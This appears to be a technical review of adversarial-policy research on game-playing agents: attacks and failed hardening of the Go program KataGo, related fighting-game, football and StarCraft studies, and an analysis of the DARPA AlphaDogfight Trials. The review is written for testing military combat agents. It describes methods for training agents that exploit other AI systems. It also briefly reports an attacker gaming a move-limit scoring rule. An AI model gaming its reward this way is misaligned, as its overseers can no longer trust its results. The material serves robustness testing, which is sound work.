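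The first attacker took one corner of the board and scattered stones over the rest, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. KataGo lost because the computer rules it was trained on don't count territory that still contains enemy stones. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo predicted, on average, that it would win by about 134 points when it was one move from losing by 86. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

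The first attacker's wins may reflect a quirk of scoring, because human players would normally agree to remove such stones before counting. Wang and colleagues wrote a patch that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the attacker then lost every game. They trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it won without the passing trick. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. With the patch removed, it won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits.

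More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

Training this second attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days, or about six years, on a single V100 graphics processor, which was 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. At around 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo without search by a different trick, but its win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits was still close to zero. It struggled against any version with search until nearly 500 million of its 545 million steps. A tester who ran out of computing time at 400 million steps would have reported that KataGo with search was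 sound.

### How the trap works

A Go expert on the team analysed one of the attacker's wins in detail. The attacker opens poorly, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 90 per cent. At move 20 the attacker starts a small group of stones that any experienced player would consider dead, and KataGo surrounds it. From move 74 the attacker slowly surrounds KataGo's stones, which by now form a ring around the group. Until move 189, KataGo could save the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. It plays elsewhere instead, and losing the ring loses it the game.

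In a typical loss, KataGo is more than 99 per cent confident for most of the game and changes its estimate only at the end, often one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that such programs misjudge groups that loop round and join up with themselves. These groups are normally very rare, so self-play would have provided few examples. (Wu later added such positions to KataGo's training, and retrained attackers still beat it, as *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found.)

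Simple scripts did not do as well as the trained attacker. Wang and colleagues tried several, including one that plays at random along the edge of the board and one that mirrors KataGo's moves. The edge script won 45 per cent of its games as white against unpatched KataGo without search. No script worked well once KataGo used four visits of search, and none worked well against the patched version even without search. The scripts were crude, and a determined expert might have written a better one. But many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness.

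When the trap fails, the attacker usually loses almost the entire board. In training this makes no difference, because a loss by one point counts the same as a loss by two hundred. An enemy with a single expensive aircraft would think hard before trying a manoeuvre that leaves it helpless if it fails, while a commander with hundreds of cheap drones might accept the odds. To find the weaknesses an enemy would actually use, a red team has to make the attacker's reward depend on how much it loses.

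### Beginners, other programs and a human imitator

The attacker is bad at Go. One of the paper's authors, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with black and 65.5 with white. The team then put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a novice's rank of about 17 kyu. Its search still assumed that it was facing KataGo, which may have caused some of its losses. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. This cycle is hard to reconcile with the spinning-top picture of games, in which a program near the tip should rarely lose to a player so far below it.

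Wang and colleagues next ran the attacker, without retraining, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs. An attacker trained on the latest version of KataGo also did worse against an older, weaker version, and one trained on the older version did worse against the latest. A red policy trained against the previous release of blue is therefore a poor test of the new release.

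The method worked far better against other programs when a person used it than when the trained attacker did. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to set the trap unaided. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then on the server, a custom version of KataGo run by other people, and also won after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional given nine stones would beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other players have since used the trap against several more programs.

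For a red team, the most useful result in the paper may be that a person could use the attack. This shows that the attacker had found an idea that works in many positions and that a person can explain, rather than a fragile sequence of moves. It also weakens the objection that no real enemy gets millions of practice games against blue, since Pelrine didn't need them. Someone has to find the weakness only once, on any sufficiently similar copy, and a captured or exported drone might provide that copy.

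The attack lost nothing in moving from training to the server because the rules of Go are the same in both. A red agent that wins in a combat simulator, however, may win only by exploiting one of its flaws, and then the attack would not work outside the simulator.

### Skill and exploitability across training methods

KataGo is a single program, and its weakness might be specific to Go. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) looked for the same gap between skill and robustness in a simple fighting game. They trained agents by four methods, with five random seeds each, then froze every agent and trained three new attackers against it. One method, EMAgnet, keeps a network close to a running average of its own past weights. Its agents beat those from both versions of plain PPO in direct matches, yet attackers scored more against them than against agents from any other method. Agents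 from prioritised fictitious self-play beat all their rivals, but were not significantly harder to exploit than the PPO agents. The only significant differences in exploitability were between EMAgnet and prioritised self-play, and these were barely significant (p = 0.048 and 0.045), so the full ranking may not be reliable.

The game includes a charged attack that requires holding a button for 15 consecutive decisions and then releasing it in a chosen direction. Random play produces this about once in 100,000 tries, and almost none of the agents learned it. The attackers used the same algorithm and settings as one of the victims, so they would probably have missed it too. In combat simulation, a learned red may likewise never find a weakness in blue that it can exploit only after long preparation that earns no reward, such as a wide detour before an attack.

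The delay between choosing an action and carrying it out also affected play. When McDonald and colleagues removed it, play became purely reactive, and when they made it long, play became close to random. A single simulator setting can therefore determine which tactics are possible, and so which weaknesses the red side can find.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, the attackers gained less against later versions of the Liar's Poker agent, which could mean that the agent had become sounder. But each attacker trained for only one million steps, and KataGo's history suggests that little can be inferred from a weak attack.

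### Attackers that read the victim's network

Gleave and colleagues' attackers could see only what the victim did. Wang and colleagues' attackers could also query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) let the attacker see the victim's internal state during the game. This is a *white-box* attack, whereas a *black-box* attack treats the victim as part of the environment.

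The game was simulated football, in which each agent controls a team of eleven. Casper and colleagues trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each, and then trained four kinds of attacker for the same length of time:

- a black-box attacker, which saw only the pitch;
- one that also received the probabilities of the victim's next actions and the victim's estimate of how well it was doing;
- one that received the activity of the last layer of the victim's network;
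- one that received all of this.

All three white-box attackers did significantly better than the black-box one. The two that read the victim network's activity did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box attacker after 50 million. One likely reason is that reversing the sign of the victim's estimate of its own prospects gives a rough estimate of the attacker's, so the attacker doesn't have to learn this from scratch.

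Casper and colleagues call this a defender's advantage, because developers can inspect the internals of their own system and an enemy usually can't. A tenfold saving would be very useful to a military tester with limited simulator hours, but wins by a red agent with this access don't establish a weakness that a real enemy could use. A sensible procedure would be to search with a white-box attacker, work out what it is doing, and then check whether a red agent without access can do the same. The football victims were also only moderately strong, having trained against a rule-based bot and one another, and it is an open question whether the saving would be as large against a stronger agent such as KataGo.

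### Attacks by partners and bystanders

In all the games so far, one side's gain is the other's loss. In other games, a fall in the victim's score is harder to interpret. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives an example from a game in which players earn reward by collecting coins. An ordinary attacker reduced every victim's reward to zero by refusing to collect any. This shows nothing about the victims, since no agent could have done well with that attacker. The paper's own method rules out such sabotage and still finds weaknesses. In a cooperative cooking game, an agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with the partner this method produced.

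In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained attackers that belonged to neither side. The attackers were neutral units in StarCraft II battles between the victims and opponents run by the game, and extra cars in a driving simulator. They took no part in the victims' task and could affect it only through the shared environment.

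Such an attacker doesn't know what the victim is rewarded for, so it can't just reverse the sign. Peng and colleagues reward it for visible signs of failure, mainly damage to the victim and delay to its task, with weights that they set by hand. The attackers also see only their own surroundings and learn the outcome when the episode ends. A second network M therefore estimates a reward for each step from the attackers' observations o₁, o₂ and so on. Training adjusts M to minimise

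(R − Σ M(oₜ))²,

where R is the final outcome and the sum runs over the whole episode. In effect, M spreads one late result over the steps that led to it.

| Victims' task | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large walker against 30 small units | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed force of ten against ten | 96% | 0% |
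| Three cars on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

A blue system that copes with every red aircraft might still fail because of a drone that appears to belong to a civilian and never fires, a threat that two-sided combat tests leave out.

It is less clear how much of the damage required learning. Peng and colleagues compared their attack only with no attack, while Gleave and colleagues also tested opponents that moved at random or lay limp. The highway test put three hostile cars on a road with three victims and two other vehicles. Cars driving at random in the same places would also have caused some collisions and delays, so the results don't show how much of the fall from 100 to 12 per cent was due to the attackers' training.

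## Experiments in training agents to resist learned attackers

When an attacker beats blue, the obvious fix is to train blue against it. Gleave and colleagues retrained a runner this way, but it lost to a new attacker that tripped it. They still thought the method was worth scaling up, because the new attacker could no longer win by confusing the runner. Guo, Wu and colleagues also found, in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (2021), that agents retrained against strong attackers became more resistant.

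Neither result shows whether repeated repairs eventually produce a sound agent. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied this question in Go, which ought to be an easy case. KataGo plays far better than any human, an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and the developers knew they had to guard against the ring trap, which even a novice can learn to avoid. The researchers examined three defences, and new attackers beat all of them.

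### Three definitions of robustness

No program can promise to win every game, so Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three other ways:

- *Human robustness.* An all-knowing observer may hand any of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. If that person, without hindsight, would reliably get a much better result, the program is not human-robust.
- *Training-compute robustness.* This is the least computing that anyone would need to train an attacker that beats the program at a chosen rate, without searching more than the program does. For a rate of 50 per cent it can't exceed the cost of the program itself, because a copy would win half the games.
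- *Inference-compute robustness.* This is how fast the program's results against an attacker improve as it searches longer before each move.

A successful attack puts an upper limit on training-compute robustness, and a failed one puts no limit on it at all.

A visit is roughly one position examined during search, so at one visit KataGo plays straight from its network. By the end of 2023, it was superhuman at 64 visits. The air-combat policies described so far don't search at all, so the low-visit results are probably the closer comparison for a military tester.

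### Training on attack positions

Wu, KataGo's creator, built the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games started from handwritten positions based on the ring trap. Wu added more positions as online players found other versions of the trap, until these games made up a few tenths of a per cent of the total. The original attacker stopped winning against KataGo.

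Tseng and colleagues then resumed training that attacker against the hardened KataGo. The attacker's win rate recovered from 0 to 92 per cent with a slight variant of the old trap, using 8 per cent as much computing as the defence had. More search helped KataGo. A retrained attacker won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 27 per cent when it used 65,536.

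Another attacker, trained from an early copy of the original saved before it had learned the ring trap, learned a different attack. It leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a sequence that depends on capturing one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and a dead group of the attacker's stones comes back to life. The attack works even though KataGo had trained under this rule and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden points. This "gift" attack won 91 per cent of games against KataGo at 512 visits. Training the attacker took 6 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

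Before it found the gift attack, this attacker had learned to prolong games until they reached a 900-move limit, when the software scored the unfinished board. Tseng and colleagues worried that it could win this way from positions it would lose if play continued. They began counting such games as losses, which cut their share from 59 to 22 per cent. Penalising them more heavily than ordinary losses cut it to zero.

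In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May the gift attacker's win rate had dropped from 91 per cent to zero, and the retrained ring attacker's from 65 to 3 per cent. So Tseng and colleagues trained yet another attacker, which built a larger, oblong ring and won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. (They did not attack the larger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing that month.)

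### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's defence relied on people to notice each attack and write positions for it. Tseng and colleagues automated this process, starting from the unhardened 2022 version of KataGo. In each of nine rounds, they froze the latest attacker and trained KataGo on games, 18 per cent against that attacker and 82 per cent against itself. Then they froze KataGo and trained the attacker until it won most of its games or had used up the round's computing budget.

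KataGo soon learned to beat each attacker more than 95 per cent of the time at 256 visits. Its nine rounds of training took 282 days on a single V100 graphics processor, while the attackers' nine rounds took 5,114 days, about eighteen times as long.

The ninth attacker, which KataGo never trained against, still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained two new attackers that had never played any of KataGo's intermediate versions. They won 81 and 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, and the first used less than 5 per cent as much computing as its victim. Both rediscovered the ring trap in new forms. One leaves many of its own stones open to capture. KataGo could save itself by taking one, but it protects a link in its ring instead and loses the whole ring on the next move.

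The attackers' slightly larger search in these games, 600 visits to KataGo's 512, doesn't explain the result. With their search cut to 64 visits, the two fresh attackers and the gift attacker still won between 55 and 91 per cent of their games.

The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, so someone following the rounds as they happened could have concluded too soon that those versions were robust. The ninth attacker then beat all of those versions. The earlier attackers had probably got stuck on the first strategy that partly worked.

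### A different kind of network

KataGo's network is convolutional, so it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu suspected that such a network learns a local method of judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on large groups. A vision transformer can relate any part of the board directly to any other, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. It reached the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals.

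The transformer was also vulnerable to the ring trap. The original attacker won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained one won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. Training and retraining the attacker took more than four times as much computing in total as training the transformer, although the retraining alone took less.

The table collects the main results against the hardened programs. Cost is the attacker's total training as a share of its victim's.

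| Defence | Attacker | Cost | Visits | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | Retrained ring | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
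| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh, from early copy | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh, from early copy | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh, from full ring attacker | 9% | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh, from full ring attacker | 9% | 4,096 | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

### What hardening bought, and its price

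With at least 16 visits, each version of KataGo in the nine-round experiment usually defeated all the attackers from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games against them.

New attacks also became harder to find at high search. Both fresh attackers almost never won at 4,096 visits, and they had stopped improving. This plateau does not prove that the hardened KataGo is safe, since the original attacker had also trained for hundreds of processor-days without progress before it improved. Hardening brought no such gain at low search. After 500 processor-days, one fresh attacker was winning over 60 per cent of games at 256 visits, and it reached that point sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the unhardened KataGo.

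People found some of the new attacks hard to copy. Pelrine, the Go expert who had mastered the original trap, could make the gift attack work at one visit but not at 256 or 512. One of the retrained ring attacks took more than 20 attempts. The larger ring was much easier, and Pelrine beat the December 2023 network with it at 4,096 visits on the third try.

The nine-round KataGo lost some ordinary playing strength as it gained defences. At 4,096 visits it was 107 Elo points weaker than the version it started from, which beat it in 66 per cent of their games. The mixture of training games was already a compromise between strength and defence. In trial runs, drawing 80 per cent or less of the training data from self-play often weakened KataGo badly, while 95 per cent or more slowed its progress against the attacker. The developers of a combat system would also have to decide how much general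 strength to give up for better defences, and they would have to guess how likely an enemy is to find the weakness they want to remove.

### Why the repairs did not generalise

The stones inside the ring varied from round to round, from a small living group to a very large one and later to a diamond shape. A person who could beat one version of the ring trap could almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo had to learn each version more or less separately.

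Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays opponents of its own strength that choose moves the same way has little reason to explore, and can settle on a rule for judging groups that works in nearly every game it plays. The transformer supports this explanation, because it had a different network but learned the same way. It also became more vulnerable to the ring trap as it grew stronger. In one small position that Black was winning, it gave White an 80 per cent chance of winning at 512 visits, which fell to 2 per cent when the experimenters moved a single stone to break the ring. The transformer had only 16 layers, though, and they don't rule out that a much deeper one would do better.

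The defence may also have been trained against too few attacks. KataGo quickly learned to beat any *fixed* attacker, so Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection might cover the whole family of attacks. The obstacle is the resources needed to produce the attackers. They also suggest PSRO-style training, or a defender that keeps learning while the attacker learns to exploit it. The latter would conflict with the practice of freezing a system once it has passed its tests.

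### Forgetting and going round in circles

Keeping the old games in KataGo's training data mattered because an arms race without them can cycle through the same strategies, as self-play can. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from matching pennies, where each player secretly chooses heads or tails. Blue wins if the coins match, and red wins if they differ.

Suppose blue and red each choose heads or tails, blue wins if the choices match, and blue plays heads 40 per cent of the time. Red's best response is to play heads every time, which wins 60 per cent of games. Retrained against that red, blue also learns to play heads every time. It now beats the old red in every game but loses every game to a new red that always plays tails. Blue then switches to tails, red switches back to heads, and the cycle repeats. Blue's exploitability is 0.1 before the first retraining and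 0.5 after each one, and blue never reaches the equilibrium, which is to play heads half the time at random.

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) reports forgetting in a simulated wind farm. A controller steered two turbines while an adversary falsified their sensor readings, much as electronic warfare does to an aircraft. In the arms-race version, each new controller trained only against the latest adversary. The best of these controllers produced 7.9 per cent more power than turbines without steering, even in its worst case, whereas a controller trained with random sensor noise lost 39 per cent. But the controller from round nine could no longer work with accurate sensors, and the one from round six could no longer cope with ordinary noise.

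Controllers trained against all earlier adversaries at once did better with honest sensors in nearly every round, but they too forgot how to use them after round eight. Quick and colleagues warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results. Their final comparison tested the winning controller against the strongest adversary from each training method, not against a new one trained to beat it. Within the arms race, adversaries generally dominated the controllers they had trained against, so the 7.9 per cent figure probably makes the winning controller look more robust than it is.

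Results have been better in games where the players' interests partly coincide. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* trained agents against attackers that could not simply sabotage the game. Those agents kept high scores against new attackers of two kinds that were limited in the same way. The games were much smaller problems than Go.

### Defences that come with a proof

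PATROL tries to avoid the chase by training towards an equilibrium from the start. It keeps several policies for each side. In every iteration it finds the strongest opponent in the pool for each policy, trains the policy against that opponent with PPO, and repeats. Guo and colleagues offer a proof that this converges to a pair of policies, π\* for red and β\* for blue, such that

u(π, β\*) ≤ u(π\*, β\*) + ε for every red policy π,

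where ε is an error that shrinks with more training games. If so, no attacker can do noticeably better against blue than the red that trained alongside it.

The guarantee covers only two-player, zero-sum games with simultaneous moves and smooth payoffs. It describes where training eventually ends up, not the result after any particular amount of training. It also doesn't ensure that blue will win often. In You Shall Not Pass, one of PATROL's two players won only 24 per cent of games against its own training opponent.

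One step of the proof is weak because it applies an inequality derived for one small training update to the whole distance between the current policy and the equilibrium. In general, that is valid only if the payoff function is concave for one player and convex for the other, and PATROL's main theoretical claim is that it works without this condition.

Guo and colleagues used two methods to train new attackers against PATROL's agents in four MuJoCo games, a simulated table-tennis game and StarCraft II. On average, the attackers did no better than the agents' own training opponents, and they no longer behaved strangely. Against ordinary self-play agents, attackers did do better than the training opponents.

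Guo and colleagues used the same attacker settings against every defence to keep the comparison fair. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) studied attackers that learn to distort an agent's sensor readings. They found that the settings that produce the strongest attacker against one defence are often ineffective against another. A defence can therefore look robust in such a comparison because nobody tuned an attacker for it. They used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, where earlier work typically used between 30 and 200. These attackers distort sensor readings rather than act as opponents in a game, but opponents trained by PPO also depend on their settings.

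Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, propose another provable defence, for a setting where the attacker may have only partial control of the opposing agent. But Peng and colleagues report, from a few experiments, that existing defences did not stop their neutral bystander units, and a two-player guarantee wouldn't cover a third party anyway.

### Testing a hardened system

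Once a red opponent has taken part in blue's training, its results no longer measure blue's robustness, only how well blue has learned that opponent. If a tester had checked the nine-round KataGo only against the attackers it trained on, KataGo with enough search would have lost just a low single-digit percentage of games, and the tester would have missed the weakness that the two new attackers found. Ding's new attackers also beat agents from a league that already contained exploiters.

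Testing such a system requires a *held-out attacker*, a red agent trained after blue's final version is frozen, so that blue has never trained on its games. If the developers then use those games to repair blue, the attacker is no longer held out and the tester has to train another.

Testing against one held-out attacker isn't enough, because the result depends heavily on where the attacker's training starts. Training from an early copy of the original attacker led to the gift attack, which a red already trained to use the ring trap might never have found. But the attacker that did best at high search against the nine-round KataGo was the ninth, which had been trained through all the earlier rounds. When Tseng and colleagues started an attacker from a copy of KataGo, it made no progress in 50 million steps. A combat tester who starts red from a copy of blue, because it can already fly, might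 have the same problem.

Shrinking the scenario to save computing can hide a weakness. The ring and gift attacks worked only on boards of at least 11 by 11 points, and one attacker needed 15 by 15. Similarly, a blue agent that survives every duel may have a fault that appears only with more aircraft or more space.

Attackers trained against another system can provide a first check without further training. The ninth attacker won 66 per cent of games at 256 visits against the December 2023 KataGo, which it had not trained against. But a ring attacker trained against the December network won only 5 per cent of games against the nine-round version, even though newly trained attackers could beat that version most of the time. A win by a reused attacker is therefore informative, but a loss does not remove the need to train a new one.

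## The AlphaDogfight Trials as a tournament of learned opponents

In 2019 and 2020 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the AlphaDogfight Trials, the best-known contest between air-combat agents. Eight teams wrote programs that flew a simulated fighter in one-against-one gun fights within visual range. In August 2020 the winning program beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none. The trials show how learned agents fare against opponents from other laboratories, but nobody froze a finalist and trained a new attacker against it, as researchers did with the Go program KataGo. The rule for scoring hits is simple enough to work through by hand.

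### A ladder of test opponents

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran the trials and supplied the simulator, which used JSBSim for the flight physics. It also built opponents for the teams to train against. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, arrange them as a ladder:

| Opponent | How it flies | What APL meant it to represent |
|---|---|---|
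| Zombie | Straight and level at a fixed speed | A cruise missile |
| Rosie | Small changes of height and speed at set times | A simple turning fight |
| BUD FSM | Recognises the state of the fight and plays a scripted response | A novice pilot |
| AlphaMav0 | Follows a policy trained by self-play, without human input | An expert pilot |

"FSM" stands for finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a few modes and switches between them on fixed conditions. When an FSM agent detects an opponent closing from behind, it might switch to a "flare" mode and slow sharply so that the opponent overshoots. The mode sets a desired heading, height and speed, and a controller turns those into movements of the stick and throttle.

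The last column gives APL's intentions. Self-play without human input is no particular reason to expect that AlphaMav0 flies like a human expert.

APL gave its opponents to the teams before the first trial and kept updating them, so they were training partners as much as yardsticks.

### How the Coliseum chose opponents

APL trained its learned agents in a framework called the Coliseum, which worked like this:

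1. Keep a pool of frozen past versions of the agent.
2. Let the newest version fight opponents drawn from the pool.
3. From time to time, measure how many of these fights it wins.
4. When it wins often enough, add a frozen copy of it to the pool and go on training.

In step 2, the Coliseum estimated each agent's skill by its Elo rating and was more likely to draw higher-rated agents as opponents. DeMay and colleagues wanted variety, so that the learner would not overfit to one opponent, and rivals near its own level, so that it would keep improving. But Elo ratings can't represent cycles, so a low-rated old agent that could beat the newest one would seldom be drawn, whereas prioritised fictitious self-play would favour it.

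The simulator gave its true score only at the end of a fight, so an agent early in training had little feedback to learn from. Developers often add rewards for good positions during the fight, but DeMay and colleagues warn that these tend to encourage unintended behaviour and limit the agent to solutions its developers already had in mind. APL used a curriculum in which the agent began with an easier task, and the Coliseum moved it a step closer to the full dogfight each time it reached the required win rate.

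### The format and the scores

In the first trial, in November 2019, the teams flew an F-15C against APL's agents. For the second trial, in January 2020, APL supplied a more capable red agent, and DARPA changed the aircraft to an F-16, partly to show that the approach would carry over to another aircraft (DARPA, 2020). The pandemic delayed the final, and APL added a virtual round in May in which the teams fought one another.

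The final lasted three days. On 18 August each team fought five APL opponents. The next day the teams played a round robin of 20 fights per pairing, from starting positions that ranged from offensive to defensive. On 20 August the top four played a knockout of 20 fights per match, with every fight starting from a neutral position.

Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17 kills to 2 in one semi-final, and Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13 to 2 in the other. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the final. Over the whole event, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, Heron's agent shot down computer opponents 213 times and lost its own aircraft 16 times.

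Pope, Ide and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, describe the competitors in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (2021) as ranging from rule-based systems to fully learned ones. The results therefore compare whole engineering efforts, and Heron's victory can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because the runner-up used it too.

### Where Heron's head-on attack came from

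Heron called its agent Falco. Brett Darcey, the company's vice president, described its training in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020). Heron began with the soft actor-critic algorithm, got stuck, and started again with PPO. The reward was simple and depended mainly on the angle and distance to the target. The opponents came from a league much like AlphaStar's, and the final agent had 31 years of simulated flying experience. After the match, Ben Bell, Heron's lead machine-learning engineer, told an audience that Falco had trained against 102 other agents with different rewards and network designs, Tech Monitor reported.

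Falco became known for flying straight at its opponent and shooting it head-on. Nobody at Heron had programmed this. Darcey guessed that the agents in the league became so good at ordinary dogfighting that few could get behind another for a steady shot, and many fights ended in draws. The agents that rose to the top instead took a shot during the *merge*, the moment when two aircraft meet head-on and pass, and tried to set up more such passes if the first one didn't settle the fight.

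If Darcey is right, the quality of the opposition mattered as much as the algorithm. An agent that only had to beat Zombie or BUD FSM could have won by getting behind them, so it would not have needed to learn other tactics.

An analyst who based red's rules on pilot training would probably have left out gunshots from the front. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a Navy squadron commander explains that training rules forbid these shots because of the risk of collision, so most pilots never acquire the habit. The commander also considers them low-probability shots for a human.

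### What a head-on pass was worth

The simulator fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2 degrees wide, or one degree either side of the nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

(3000 − d) / 2500,

which rises from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. Closer than 500 feet it dropped back to zero. Each aircraft started with a health of 1 and lost when its health reached zero, or when it went below 1,000 feet. After 300 seconds the fight was a draw.

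Suppose that two aircraft approach head-on at a combined closing speed of v feet per second, and that one keeps its aim perfectly. It crosses the 2,500 feet of the damage zone in 2500/v seconds. Over that time the damage rate climbs evenly from 0 to 1, so it averages ½, and the whole pass deals

½ × 2500/v = 1250/v.

This is at least 1, and therefore a kill, if the closing speed v is at most 1,250 feet per second, or about 740 knots, as when two aircraft approach each other at 370 knots each. At 500 miles per hour each, they close at about 870 knots, and a perfect pass removes 85 per cent of the target's health, so a second perfect pass destroys it.

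The attacker deals most of the damage near the end of the approach. By the time the distance has shrunk to d feet, it has dealt ((3000 − d)/2500)² of the total. That share is a quarter at 1,750 feet, halfway through the zone, and 77 per cent at 800 feet. The last 300 feet account for the other 23 per cent. The table compares an aircraft that holds its aim down to 500 feet with one that breaks off at 800.

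| Closing speed | Time in the zone | Damage if held to 500 feet | Damage if broken off at 800 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 knots | 3.0 s | 1.48 | 1.15 |
| 600 knots | 2.5 s | 1.23 | 0.96 |
| 740 knots | 2.0 s | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 900 knots | 1.6 s | 0.82 | 0.64 |

At speeds between about 574 and 740 knots, an aircraft kills its opponent in one pass if it continues toward it, but not if it turns away at 800 feet.

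Shooting from behind is just as deadly under this rule as shooting head-on. A pursuer 1,000 feet behind its target needs only 1.25 seconds of steady aim. But it must first reach that position against an opponent with the same aircraft and similar skill, whereas a neutral start gives both sides a head-on pass almost immediately.

Two agents that aimed perfectly would destroy each other at the same instant, so small errors of aim decided these fights. The cone reaches 52 feet to either side of the line of aim at 3,000 feet, but only 9 feet at 500 feet, where damage is highest. Bell told Sandboxx News (*AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*) that Heron won many of its fights with Lockheed Martin while both were shooting, because the other agent's nose was off by one degree. Aviation Today (2020) reported that Heron's agent changed its controls about ten times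 a second, while most rivals seemed to do so about 50 times. Bell thought the slower rate helped because the agent had to line up a path that would keep the opponent in the cone for the next few seconds.

Rules of this kind remain common. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an 8-degree gun zone that reaches 3.5 kilometres and gives an 80 per cent chance of a kill at every simulation step. An aircraft that keeps its target in that zone for two steps has a 96 per cent chance of a kill, so precise aim matters far less than it did in the trials.

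### Lockheed Martin's two-level agent

Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, consisted of three policies that could each fly a whole fight, and a fourth that chose between them.

- The *control zone* policy tried to settle behind the opponent, in the region from which it is very hard to shake off a pursuer. Retired fighter pilots helped to design its reward.
- The *aggressive shooter* earned more for hits at close range and took shots from the side and head-on, even when this left it open to a counter-attack.
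- The *conservative shooter* valued near and far hits equally, so it tended to keep a safe firing position and score slowly.

The engineers trained these three policies, froze them, and then trained the selector to choose among them. The selector picked a policy ten times a second, and that policy moved the controls 50 times a second. Freezing the policies had the same advantage as freezing blue. The selector used a different mix of the three against a copy of PHANG-MAN than against an opponent that moved at random.

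Pope and colleagues compared thirteen versions of the agent in fights with three learned opponents. The version they entered in the final had the best overall record:

| Opponent | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of the two-level agent | 64 | 15 |
| Conservative shooter alone | 62 | 26 |
| Aggressive shooter alone | 65 | 16 |

That is 77 per cent of the fights that had a winner. PHANG-MAN stood second out of eight after two days of the final, one against APL's scripted and learned agents and one against the other teams. It then won only 20 per cent of its fights against Heron.

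Lockheed Martin trained all three opponents in the table, and two of them were parts of the agent under test. PHANG-MAN had evidently not learned from practice against them to hold a head-on pass to the end. Pope and colleagues found that it scored 7 per cent more hits than Heron's agent, but from farther away, and that it stopped attacking inside 800 feet to get a better position for the next exchange, while Heron's agent kept attacking. In most fights, Heron's agent shot down PHANG-MAN in the first exchange but was left with very little health.

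The damage rule gives roughly this result. At 740 knots, an aircraft that breaks off at 800 feet deals 0.77 damage and leaves its opponent with 0.23 health, while the opponent deals 1 damage if it can still keep its aim.

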